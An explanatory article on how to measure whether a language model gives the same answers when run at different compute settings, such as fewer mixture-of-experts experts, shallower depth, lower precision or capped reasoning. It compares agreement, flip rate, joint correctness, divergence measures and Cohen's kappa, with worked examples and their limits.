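# Agreement between a model's outputs at different compute settings as a measure of reliability

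## Models that run at more than one compute setting

A compute setting fixes or limits how much computation an AI model does when it runs. Many language models can run at several settings, which may differ in how many of the model's internal parts are active, how many layers it uses, how precisely its numbers are stored, or how long it reasons in writing before answering. Answer agreement is the share of test questions on which the model gives the same answer at two settings, right or wrong. Some researchers have proposed it as evidence that a model will stay reliable when the setting changes.

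Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, has 128 small subnetworks, called experts, in each layer and normally runs 8 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A company serving the model could lower that number to 6 to speed up replies when traffic is high. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* that, with 6 experts, the model kept 97.5% of its usual benchmark score on knowledge questions and did at least as well as before on mathematics and code. Across nine models, keeping about two thirds of the selected experts preserved 98.8% of performance on average.

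The service's scores have hardly changed, but some users now get a different answer from the one they would have had an hour earlier. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) cut compute in the same way and compared replies prompt by prompt. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 1.8 points. But when the prompt discouraged refusals, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by 6.6 to 18.4 points on three of the nine models.

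Operators have good reason to want an adjustable compute setting, because demand can change faster than they can add machines. In a day of requests to Microsoft's Azure service, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025, *NestedFP*) found that the rate varied between 17 and 98 a second within a single hour. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025, *BrownoutServe*) report that starting a new copy of a large model takes more than a minute. Lowering the expert count, by contrast, takes one line of configuration in vLLM or llama.cpp, two widely used programs for serving models.

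Keeping fewer experts is not an ideal remedy for a surge in requests. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues timed six models on one type of graphics processor. Keeping two thirds of the experts sped up text generation by 15 to 28% with eight requests running together, but with 128 the gain was at most 5% on four of the six models. A large batch still uses nearly every expert, so the processor must read nearly all of them from memory.

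### How each kind of setting changes the computation

In mixture-of-experts models, the compute setting is the number of experts used for each token, k. Under top-k routing, a small network called the router scores all the experts in a layer for each token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the k highest-scoring experts, weighted by their scores. Lowering k drops the experts with the lowest weights, so removing a quarter of the selected experts removes less than a quarter of the total weight. This helps explain why small cuts reduce performance so little.

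When a mixture-of-experts model runs with a smaller k, the number of experts used per token, many models rescale the remaining experts' weights so that they still sum to one. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that this inflates the layer's output. For example, if four experts have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, dropping the last raises the others to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. If the experts' outputs are about equal in size and mostly unrelated in direction, the squared size of the combined output is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which rises from 0.30 to 0.36. In the layer outputs they tabulate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the variance roughly doubled each time they halved k. Later layers then receive inputs at a different scale than in training, and their routers may pick different experts than they would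 at full k. This is one way an answer can change without answers getting worse on average.

Large cuts in the number of experts make answers worse. Kim and colleagues found that the same model's average score on eight knowledge and common-sense tests fell from 74.4% with eight experts to 66.5% with four and 42.0% with two.

A nested model contains smaller models that share its weights. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) builds one by ranking a model's components (neurons, attention heads, whole layers) by how much each contributes to the model's output. A smaller version keeps only the highest-ranked components of each kind, so a larger version includes everything the smaller one uses. Where the smaller version drops a layer, the signal passes around it unchanged. Its successor, *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), packs models of 30, 23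 and 12 billion parameters into one file. The file takes 58.9 gigabytes of memory, while separate copies would take an estimated 126.1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the three sizes score 88.5%, 85.6% and 78.5%. During training, each size learned to imitate the output probabilities of the original 30-billion-parameter model, which ought to make their answers more similar, as well as their scores.

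A model's depth can vary while its width stays fixed. With early exit, a model stops partway through its layers and predicts from there, either at a layer fixed in advance or once a confidence measure passes a threshold. *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced Accordion, a model that varies its depth by repeating layers. Accordion has 24 layers and can run none, the first 3, 6 or 9, or all 12 layers of a middle block a second time. The user picks one of these five depths for each request. The average score over 37 benchmark tasks rises from 47.05 at the shallowest depth to 50.06 at the deepest, and the middle depth achieves 89% of that gain. The training objective did not reward agreement between depths.

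A model can fail at greater depth on prompts it passed at lower depth. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the fine-tuned version of Accordion scores 65.99% at middle depth and 60.07% at full depth, so at least 5.9% of the prompts went from pass to fail. Each prompt got one randomly sampled response, so chance may account for part of the drop.

Quantization keeps a model's structure but stores its numbers with fewer bits, which rounds them. Rounding shifts every output probability slightly, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied answers. Lee and colleagues split each 16-bit weight into two 8-bit halves, so the model can run at full precision using both halves or at 8 bits using only the upper half. Standard 8-bit versions of four models scored within 0.9 points of the 16-bit originals on three benchmarks. In a one-minute replay of fluctuating traffic,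 switching between the two precisions met the speed target as well as 8-bit alone did, while running at 16 bits over 68% of the time. With such switching, two people who ask the same question seconds apart could reach different versions of the model. *MorphServe* (2025) describes a finer-grained scheme that swaps individual layers between full and reduced precision as load changes.

Unlike the previous settings, reasoning effort changes the number of tokens, not the computation for each token. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the budget scheme that Taghibakhshi and colleagues describe for *Star Elastic*, the software counts the tokens in those steps and ends the reasoning at a preset limit, say 2,000. The model must then answer from whatever it has written, even if the reasoning is unfinished. Model size and reasoning effort can also be adjusted together.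 Over a wide range of budgets, they got their best trade-off between accuracy and speed by using the 23-billion-parameter model for the reasoning and the 30-billion-parameter model for the answer.

### Who sets the amount, and when

In the opening case an operator picks one setting for every request, but the setting can also vary according to a policy. *MoE-PHDS* (Hannah, Zibakhsh and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes mixture-of-experts models to run at several values of k, and suggests setting k by system load, type of request or the customer's service tier. Two customers could then get different settings at the same time. In each case the amount of computation is known before the model reads the question, so a tester can run the same questions at each setting and compare the outputs.

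Input-dependent methods set the amount of computation while the model is running. Examples are early exit on a confidence threshold and top-p routing, which adds experts for a token until their combined weight reaches a threshold, so a token with one dominant expert uses less computation than a token with many middling ones. Hannah and colleagues prefer a single global k because response times otherwise vary with the content of the request. Input-dependent methods also make agreement harder to measure, since the reduced setting no longer corresponds to one amount of computation. A tester can still compare the whole rule with the full model, but the result will depend on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test.

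Some serving methods steer tokens towards experts that other requests in the batch already need, so an answer can depend on those other requests. The system from Hu and colleagues diverts a share of tokens to merged experts, each of which replaces several originals. It adjusts that share as response times rise and fall, so it also responds to other users' traffic.

An operator can also compress a model permanently, either by pruning experts, neurons or layers or by quantizing the model once and discarding the original. This saves memory, unlike lowering k, the number of experts used per token, which leaves the idle experts loaded in case some token needs them. Users whose service moves to a compressed copy encounter the difference once, much as they would with a new model version. A service that varies k with load may raise or lower it at any time, so its users may encounter the difference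 repeatedly.

### What a benchmark score averages away

Nearly all the results above are averages over questions, which don't show which questions the model got right. Here is an invented example in which a model answers ten multiple-choice questions at a reference setting (the full or default setting, which a tester compares the others with) and again at a reduced setting.

| Question | Correct answer | Reference setting | Reduced setting |
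|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | A | A |
| 4 | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | D |
| 7 | C | C | A |
| 8 | D | B | D |
| 9 | A | C | A |
| 10 | C | D | D |

Both settings score 7 out of 10, so a report of benchmark accuracy would show no change, but their answers differ on four questions. The reduced setting loses questions 6 and 7 and gains questions 8 and 9. Answer agreement is 6 out of 10, which includes question 10, where both settings give the same wrong answer. If the reduced setting had chosen A on that question, the answers would differ on five questions and the scores would still be equal.

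Someone who only wants to know how capable the model is can ignore the cancelling, but the person who got a correct answer to question 6 yesterday and a wrong one today isn't helped by a stranger now getting a correct answer to question 8. Real scores can hide the same cancelling. After reinforcement learning, Accordion scores 89.83% on IFEval at each of its three greatest depths. It could have passed the same prompts each time, or different prompts, with dozens of differences between depths.

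Hannah and colleagues argue that outputs "should remain consistent" across values of k, the number of experts, if operators are to vary k without altering the user's experience. They measured consistency by answer agreement and reported higher agreement for one flexible model than for pairs of separately trained models. Consistency is a sensible requirement, and it applies equally to depth, precision and reasoning effort.

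It is unclear whether agreement between answers at different compute settings is the right test of reliability. The agreement rate may add little information beyond accuracy, since two settings that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. It may also poorly reflect what users experience. A multiple-choice test compares single letters, whereas users mostly read paragraphs and rarely see the same question answered at two settings. Users may also get different replies to the same question without any change in setting.

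## Choosing the settings to compare and what counts as a match

An agreement figure depends on which settings the tester compared and what they counted as the same output. Two teams that make these choices differently could run the same model on the same questions and publish figures that look incompatible.

### Which settings to compare

Testers usually compare each reduced setting with the reference setting, which would take four comparisons for Accordion's five depths. This method suits a model that an operator compresses once. But if an operator varies the number of experts with load, a user may get one answer with 6 experts and the next with 4, and never get one with the full 8. The tester then needs to compare every pair of settings, which takes ten comparisons for five settings and m(m − 1)/2 for m settings. The additional comparisons don't require running the model again, since the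 tester already has each setting's answers.

A stricter measure is the share of questions on which all the settings give the same answer. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) uses this kind of measure for repeated runs of a single setting. Adding settings can only lower the share or leave it unchanged, so a figure for three settings is not comparable with one for five. Suppose each pair among three settings disagrees on 10% of questions, which adds up to 30% across the three pairs. A question with one odd answer counts as a disagreement for two pairs, and a question with three different answers counts as one for all three, so between 10% and 15% of questions lack full agreement.

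Pairwise disagreement rates also limit one another. Write d(A,B) for the disagreement rate between settings A and B, the share of questions on which their answers differ. Then, for any three settings,

d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C).

If A and C give different answers to a question, B's answer can't match both, so the question counts towards d(A,B), d(B,C) or both. This gives the triangle inequality, d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C). If going from 8 experts to 7 changes 3% of the answers, and each further step down to 4 also changes 3%, then the answers at 8 and at 4 differ on at most 12% of questions. The true figure may be much lower, because a later step can change the same answers again or restore the original ones.

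By the same rule, comparing two reduced settings with the reference only loosely limits how often they could disagree with each other. If one disagrees with the reference on 5% of questions and the other on 6%, they could disagree with each other on between 1% and 11%.

Agreement between two settings doesn't guarantee agreement at the settings between them. Hannah and colleagues compared answers at 2 and 4 experts, and at 4 and 6, skipping 3 and 5. An answer could change at 3 experts and change back at 2, and their comparison would count it as stable. An operator who plans to use the intermediate settings has to test them.

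### Measures that count answers

For questions with short answers, Hannah and colleagues define answer agreement as

A = (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ = bᵢ],

where N is the number of questions, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two settings' answers to question i, and 1[…] equals one when the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The formula needs no answer key. An operator can therefore apply it to real users' questions, including ones to which nobody has checked the answer. The price is that a shared mistake counts as a match.

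With an answer key, a tester can separate losses (questions that go from right to wrong when the model switches from the reference setting to another) from gains (questions that go from wrong to right). The flip rate is losses plus gains, divided by the number of questions. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed it for compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, arguing that it is as easy to compute as accuracy and easier to understand than a distance between probabilities. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, instead use joint correctness, the share of questions that the model answers correctly at both settings.

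Here is an invented test of 100 multiple-choice questions.

| | Reduced setting right | Reduced setting wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference setting right | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Reference setting wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The model answered 20 questions wrong at both settings. It gave the same wrong answer on 14 of them and different wrong answers on the other 6. Every answer-level measure can be calculated from these counts.

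| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | both right + same wrong answer | 68 + 14 = 82% |
| Disagreement rate | 1 − answer agreement | 18% |
| Flip rate | losses + gains | 7 + 5 = 12% |
| Joint correctness | both right | 68% |
| Net accuracy change | gains − losses | 5 − 7 = −2 points |

All five results describe the same 200 answers, so a developer could truthfully report a two-point drop in accuracy and a critic that 18% of the answers changed.

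Joint correctness is the share of questions that both settings answer correctly, which is the 68% in the top left cell. It is easy to misread, partly because Rababah and colleagues call it "correctness agreement", which sounds like the share of questions on which the settings are both right or both wrong. That share would be 88% here. Even if two settings gave identical answers throughout, their joint correctness would only equal their accuracy. Dividing joint correctness by the reference accuracy gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the change, which is 68 out of 75, or 91%.

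Singh (2026) points out in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that joint correctness can be converted into a flip rate if both accuracies are known. The flip rate is the sum of the accuracies minus twice the joint correctness, so accuracies of 75% and 73% with joint correctness of 68% give a flip rate of 75 + 73 − 136 = 12%. Answer agreement can't be calculated this way, because right-or-wrong scores don't record whether two wrong answers were the same.

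The flip rate can also be split by direction. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) writes the reduced setting's score as the reference score plus F(2f − 1)/N, where F is the number of flips and f is the share of them that are gains. In the example, F is 12 and f is 5/12, so the reduced setting's score is 75% − 2% = 73%. When f is one half, the score does not change, whatever the value of F, as in the earlier ten-question example, where F was 4.

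### Changes from one wrong answer to another

The flip rate leaves out the six questions on which the model changed from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues exclude such changes partly because two versions of a model rarely produce exactly the same tokens when they write answers freely, so counting every difference between wrong answers could inflate the figure. They also suggest that, in multiple-choice tasks, users may care less about a change between two wrong answers.

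Dutta and colleagues found that counting changes from one wrong answer to another raises the total by 19% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, 41% on the science questions of ARC and 43% on MMLU. The increase also depends on how often the model is wrong. In their MMLU results for one 4-bit method, the share of changed answers rises from 10.7% to 16.6% for Llama2-7b, which is right 47% of the time, and from 7.4% to 9.4% for Yi-34b, which is right 75% of the time. The flip rate therefore understates changed answers most for weak models and hard tests.

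Singh's data, which compare two 4-bit versions of each of four models, give some support to the worry about inflation. On MMLU, changes between wrong answers add 40 to 52% to the flip rate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, they add 53 to 93%. An MMLU question has only three wrong options, while a GSM8K problem can have any number of wrong answers. Still, these changes are real differences in the final answers, not just in wording.

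The argument about users is weaker when the question is consistency. Someone who asks for a medicine dose twice and gets two different wrong numbers has received inconsistent advice, and at least has a warning that something is wrong. The flip rate is a reasonable way to track gains and losses in accuracy, but answer agreement is a better measure for claims about consistency.

Readers have to check whether a paper's total includes wrong-to-wrong changes. In an appendix, Dutta and colleagues report "flips" of 4.6% and 8.1% for two compressed copies of Llama2-70b, but these totals include such changes. By their own definition, which excludes them, the flip rates are 3.3% and 5.7%. The word "churn" is also ambiguous. Singh uses "accuracy-state churn" for the flip rate and "total answer churn" for the disagreement rate, and the headline figures are flip rates.

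### Comparing tokens and whole replies

Most replies are longer than a letter or a number, and one way to compare them is token by token. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and under greedy decoding it writes the most probable one. Top-1 token agreement is the share of positions at which the model ranks the same token first under both settings.

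To measure token agreement properly, the tester gives both settings the same preceding text at every position, which is called teacher forcing. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method. The original model writes a complete reply, the compressed model processes that reply, and the tester records each position where the compressed model would have chosen a different token. Because the compressed model always sees the original text, each mismatch reflects the compression alone and not an earlier mismatch. Token agreement in that comparison exceeded 96%.

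In actual use, replies are not corrected after each mismatch. When each setting writes its own reply, the first different token becomes part of the text from which the model continues, and the two replies may have little in common after that. Comparing them position by position is then nearly useless, because one extra word shifts everything after it. The natural measure is exact match, the share of prompts for which both settings produce identical token sequences.

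Two settings can agree on most tokens but rarely on a whole sequence. Suppose they agree on 99% of tokens, and agreement at each position is independent. The chance that they agree on 200 tokens in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 96% agreement, the chance is about 3 in 10,000.

*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares identical models on NVIDIA and AMD processors, which round their calculations slightly differently. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, showed 99.85% top-1 agreement on shared text, but only 44 of its 128 replies (34%), each 1,024 tokens long, were identical. If mismatches occurred independently at each token, about 21% would be identical, so the higher figure suggests that mismatches cluster in some replies. Jais, a chat model in the same study, had lower token agreement (98.76%), but 93.5% of its replies,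 which averaged 12.5 tokens, were identical. A sequence-match figure therefore means little without the length of the replies.

Mismatches are also spread very unevenly across positions. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) compares two low-level implementations of the same 8-bit arithmetic and finds a different first choice at 4.7% of positions, almost entirely where the model's two leading tokens were nearly tied. Dutta and colleagues call the gap in probability between the first and second choice the top margin. Text with many near-ties will produce more mismatches than text made up of stock phrases, so the choice of prompts also affects token agreement.

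*The Integer Alibi* reports that a comparison on shared text does not locate the exact point at which two freely written replies diverge, although in principle it should. The software processes a finished text in one pass but writes a new one token by token, and the two procedures produce different rounding errors, so a tester has to generate the replies to find out when they diverge.

Comparing settings on shared text helps diagnose how a change of precision or expert count affects the model's choices. Freely written replies are necessary for claims about what users receive. They are also the only sensible option for comparing levels of reasoning effort, because those change the text itself. Exact sequence match suits systems that depend on identical output, such as the cached replies and regression tests that *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) mentions.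 It is too strict for most other purposes because it counts a changed comma as a mismatch, just like a changed conclusion.

### Comparing probabilities

A model's first choice can stay the same while its confidence in that choice falls sharply. KL divergence registers such shifts. If P is the reference setting's probability distribution over possible tokens and Q is the reduced setting's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln[P(v)/Q(v)],

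summed over every token v. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Testers usually average it over many positions.

KL divergence can be higher when the answer stays the same than when it changes. Suppose the reference gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reduced setting gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.116 and the answer is the same. If the probabilities go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is only 0.045, but the answer changes.

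KL divergence changes when P and Q are swapped, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, and has no upper limit, so it can become very large if the reduced setting gives almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the reference. For these reasons, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, prefer two alternatives that are symmetric and range from 0 to 1. Total variation, ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint, using logarithms to base 2.

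A model's token probabilities can change a lot without changing its answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can't increase total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. For total variation, this is because opposite changes within a group cancel. If the reference setting gives 0.5 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "yes", and the reduced setting swaps those probabilities, the total variation between tokens is 0.4, but both settings give the answer yes a probability of 0.6. In one of their tests, a 4-bit model had a total variation of 0.56 from the original, while only 4.84% of its answers flipped. Part of that contrast arises because they scored the complete text of each answer option to find flips, but took total variation from the single token that would follow the prompt.

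Average KL divergence also depends on the test text. For small changes, doubling a shift in probability roughly quadruples the divergence, so a few large shifts can dominate the mean. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* attributes most of the dependence on text to this averaging, and finds total variation more stable across texts. Equal KL figures from different texts may therefore correspond to different numbers of changed tokens.

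*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) shows that the standard KL divergence function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is least reliable for the compressed models closest to the original. These are the models that people are most likely to claim are equivalent to it. The function is unreliable there because 16-bit probabilities are too coarse for such small differences. Calculating from the model's raw scores, before conversion into probabilities, avoids this problem.

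Divergences are most useful when a later step uses the probabilities themselves, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, but they are a poor substitute for counting matching answers. When Fuadi and colleagues moved Jais to 32-bit arithmetic on the AMD processor, its KL divergence from the NVIDIA reference fell by 37%, but it matched two fewer first-choice tokens and one fewer complete reply.

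### Judging whether two replies mean the same

For advice, summaries and explanations, exact matching is too strict, and there may be no short answer to compare. A person or another language model can instead judge whether each pair of replies has the same meaning. Agreement over N pairs is then (1/N) Σ J(rᵢ, sᵢ), where J is one if the judge considers replies rᵢ and sᵢ equivalent and zero if not. Of the measures of agreement, this one comes closest to what a reader would notice.

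The judge's mistakes also affect the measured agreement. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of equivalent pairs as different, two settings whose replies always mean the same thing will score 97%. Singh works out the corresponding problem for judges who grade each reply on a scale. If each grade has error variance σ², and the errors on the two replies have correlation ρ, judge error adds 2σ²(1 − ρ) to the variance of the difference between the grades. Using the same judge for both replies reduces this added variance only to the extent that the judge makes the same errors on each. The tester has to estimate σ² by having the judge grade some replies repeatedly.

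Judged equivalence can also violate the triangle inequality. A judge might accept "about two hours" and "two to three hours" as the same advice, and also "two to three hours" and "about three hours", but reject "about two hours" and "about three hours". A series of small changes can therefore each pass as a match while adding up to a change of any size.

### How answer extraction creates and hides disagreement

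Even for mathematics problems, a program has to find the final answer in the model's reply before anyone can compare it. Singh tested a small Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K problems using software that comes with two such programs, called filters. The strict filter accepts only a number directly after four hash signs. It rejected 617 replies, many because the model had put a dollar sign before the number. Switching to the flexible filter, which takes the last number in the reply, raised accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same replies.

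This effect is larger than that of many changes in compute setting. On a subset of 200 problems, Singh found that the choice of filter alone changed the right-or-wrong score of 45.5% of the replies, while replacing the model with one of ten 4-bit versions changed 28.7% on average. The sensitivity extends beyond small models and dollar signs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies three extraction rules to one fixed set of replies from the larger Qwen3-8B and gets accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

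A poor filter need not distort agreement if it fails in the same way at both settings, but it can if a change of setting alters the format of replies. For example, if replies include a dollar sign at the reference setting but not at the reduced one, the strict filter would record a disagreement on every such problem, even if all the numbers matched. *zip2zip++* (2026), which shortens the token sequences that a model processes, shows a milder version of this problem. The compressed model trailed the original by 15 points on GSM8K under a strict filter, but by only 7 under a flexible one, because it often gave the right answer without the expected template.

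A flexible filter that takes the last number in a reply can extract the wrong one. *vSkipper* (2026) examines a model trained to skip layers, which sometimes ends its reply with a line such as "Confidence: 95%", so the filter extracts 95 instead of the answer. The strict filter failed on a fifth of the original model's replies. As a result, the layer-skipping model appeared to be 5.53 points worse than the original under the flexible filter and 5.31 points better under the strict one. If two settings gave different answers but both ended with 95% confidence, the flexible filter would record a match.

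*vSkipper* addresses this by applying one combined rule to both models, using the strict filter wherever it finds an answer and the flexible filter elsewhere. Extraction rules for multiple-choice tests can need similar fixes. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) found that taking the last capital letter of a reply as the answer gave three systems scores below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's replacement rule looks first for explicit statements of an answer and sends only the replies it can't interpret to a language model.

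The tester must also decide how to treat replies in which no answer can be found. Fuadi and colleagues count them as incorrect, which works for measuring accuracy but doesn't settle whether two failures agree. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), which compares repeated runs of reasoning models, excludes them. Exclusion can overstate how well a reduced setting agrees with the reference. Suppose a tight limit on reply length leaves 10 of 100 questions without a final answer, and 86 of the remaining 90 answers match the reference. Agreement is 96% if the failures are excluded and 86% if they are counted as changes. The 86% figure is the better description for a user who got an answer at the reference setting and none at the reduced one.

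## Reading agreement beside accuracy and chance

Suppose a developer reports that two settings gave the same answer to 90% of questions. How much this shows about reliability depends on how often each setting was right. If both were right 95% of the time, they must have agreed on at least 90% of questions, but if both were right 72% of the time, they could have agreed on as little as 44%.

### How far two accuracies limit agreement

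If two settings answer the same questions with accuracies a₁ and a₂, and each question has one correct answer, their agreement can't exceed 1 − |a₁ − a₂|. When a₁ is higher, the first setting is right and the second is wrong on at least a fraction a₁ − a₂ of the questions, so their answers differ on all of these. Agreement reaches the limit when the less accurate setting is right only where the more accurate one is too, and the two give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

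The lower limit comes from questions that both settings must get right. The first is wrong on 1 − a₁ of the questions and the second on 1 − a₂. Even if these errors never overlap, they leave a₁ + a₂ − 1 of the questions on which both are right, and two right answers always match. Answer agreement A therefore satisfies

max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) ≤ A ≤ 1 − |a₁ − a₂|.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, express the lower limit on agreement as an upper limit on disagreement, which can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. They compared separately trained image classifiers, but the argument holds for any two sets of answers to the same questions.

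The lower limit can be higher when there are only two answer options, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. The limit becomes |a₁ + a₂ − 1|, which *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives for right-or-wrong results. For example, two settings that are each right on 40% of yes-or-no questions must agree on at least 20% of them, whereas with three or more options they might agree on none. The number of options doesn't affect the limit once the two accuracies add up to 100% or more.

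These limits are often wide. One fine-tuned model from Hannah and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.709 with two experts and 0.724 with four, averaged over eight sets of questions. With those accuracies, answer agreement could be anywhere from about 0.43, where more than half of the answers would have changed, to 0.98. The small gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model's answers were stable.

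A tester can sometimes narrow the range of possible agreement by calculating the limits for each task and averaging them. Suppose a change of setting raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on one task and lowers it from 80% to 70% on another of the same size. Agreement can't exceed 90% on either task, so it can't exceed 90% overall. The overall accuracies alone would allow 100% agreement, because they are the same at both settings.

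The range of possible agreement also narrows as accuracy rises. Two settings that are each 60% accurate can agree on 20% to 100% of questions. At 90% accuracy the range is 80% to 100%, and at 99% it is 98% to 100%, so high agreement on an easy test is almost guaranteed.

Joint correctness, the share of items that both settings get right, has similar limits. Rababah and colleagues show that it lies between max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) and the lower of the two accuracies. For accuracies of 0.709 and 0.724, the range is 0.43 to 0.71. A joint correctness of 0.70 is therefore close to the maximum, although it might look mediocre to a reader who assumes the maximum is 1.

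Rababah and colleagues make a related mistake themselves. Their highest joint correctness is 0.682, for a compressed copy of Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC, and they conclude that 31.8% of decisions flipped. But that figure, one minus joint correctness, also includes the questions that both versions got wrong. The accuracies they report, 80.8% and 71.0%, imply that 15.4% of decisions flipped and that both versions were wrong on 16.4% of questions.

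### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Researchers in psychology and medicine use it to compare human raters, and Geirhos and colleagues applied it to right-or-wrong results to test whether image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures as people. Let P_o be the share of questions on which two settings are both right or both wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the expected share would be

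P_e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and kappa is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is one if the settings are wrong on exactly the same questions, zero if their errors overlap as much as unrelated errors would, and negative if they overlap less. Rababah and colleagues misprint the denominator as 1 − P_o.

Here are two invented pairs of settings. The two settings in each pair are equally accurate, and they are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions.

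| | Accuracy 72% | Accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 23% | 0% |
| Losses | 5% | 5% |
| Gains | 5% | 5% |
| Agreement expected by chance (P_e) | 59.7% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | −0.05 |

In the 72% pair, the reduced setting is also wrong on 23 of every 28 questions that the reference setting gets wrong. In the 95% pair, the two settings are never wrong on the same question, so their 90% agreement is the lowest possible at that accuracy. Independent errors would overlap on about one question in 400, so kappa is slightly below zero. Answer agreement is also 90% in the 95% pair, but in the 72% pair it could be anywhere from 67% to 90%, depending on how often the two settings give the same wrong answer.

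Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa has a simple meaning when the two accuracies are equal. It is the share of questions on which the reduced setting would copy the reference's right-or-wrong result if it got the rest right or wrong independently, at the same accuracy. A kappa of 0.75 corresponds to copying on three questions out of four.

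Geirhos and colleagues had reason to test whether errors were independent because they were comparing classifiers with people, and in two of their experiments the errors overlapped little more than chance would predict. Two compute settings of one model share most or all of their weights, so a kappa above zero is expected, and a kappa near zero is a reason to check the test. On Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options, Rababah and colleagues report kappas of only 0.03 to 0.12 between four models and their 8-bit copies. When Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, applied the same 8-bit format to two other models, it changed less than 1% of answers across twelve public tasks. The low kappas therefore seem more likely to come from a difference in how Rababah and colleagues tested the originals and the copies than from rounding.

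### What kappa obscures on an easy test

Kappa is hard to interpret when a model gets nearly everything right. If both settings are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. Klein and colleagues prove that if only one is perfect, kappa is zero whatever the other's accuracy. A reference setting with 100% accuracy and a reduced setting with 99% would agree on 99% of questions but have a kappa of zero.

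Kappa can also depend on a single question. Suppose two settings each get one of 100 questions wrong. Kappa is 1 if they miss the same question but −0.01 if they miss different ones, although they agree on 98% of answers in the second case. When Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 questions, and it was wider when accuracy was nearly perfect.

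A gap in accuracy between two settings also lowers the highest kappa they can reach. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a maximum of (1 − d)²/(1 + d²) for an accuracy gap of d, which is 0.80 for a gap of ten percentage points. Two settings can reach that maximum only if their accuracies are equally far above and below 50%. With accuracies of 95% and 85%, kappa can't exceed 0.46. A low kappa on an easy test may therefore mean only that one setting is somewhat more accurate than the other.

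Kappa is also a poor measure of how much a user would notice. In both invented pairs, 10% of questions changed between right and wrong, so a user would be as likely to gain or lose a correct answer in one pair as in the other, even though the kappas were 0.75 and −0.05. Kappa is useful for checking whether two settings fail on the same questions. Answer agreement is a better measure of how often the answer changes, provided the reader also knows the lowest value it could have taken.

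On an easy test, it helps more to report disagreement separately for questions the reference gets right and those it gets wrong. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did this for image classifiers that differed only in the randomness of their training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifiers were right 94% of the time, and pairs of them disagreed on 5.7% of pictures. They disagreed on 53.8% of misclassified pictures but only 2.6% of correctly classified ones, and the overall rate was low because most pictures were classified correctly.

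### Why losses and gains nearly cancel

It is surprising that disturbing a model would create about as many right answers as it destroys. Suppose a model gets 75% of four-option questions right, and compression changes every answer with the same probability, to one of the other three options at random. There are three times as many right answers to lose as wrong answers to correct, and only one in three of the changed wrong answers would become right, so losses should outnumber gains nine to one.

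In practice, about as many answers often change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Blagojevich and Sunderland compressed a 27-billion-parameter model, built to choose from fixed lists of options, to about 4 bits per weight. Across 31,275 questions, 436 answers changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another.

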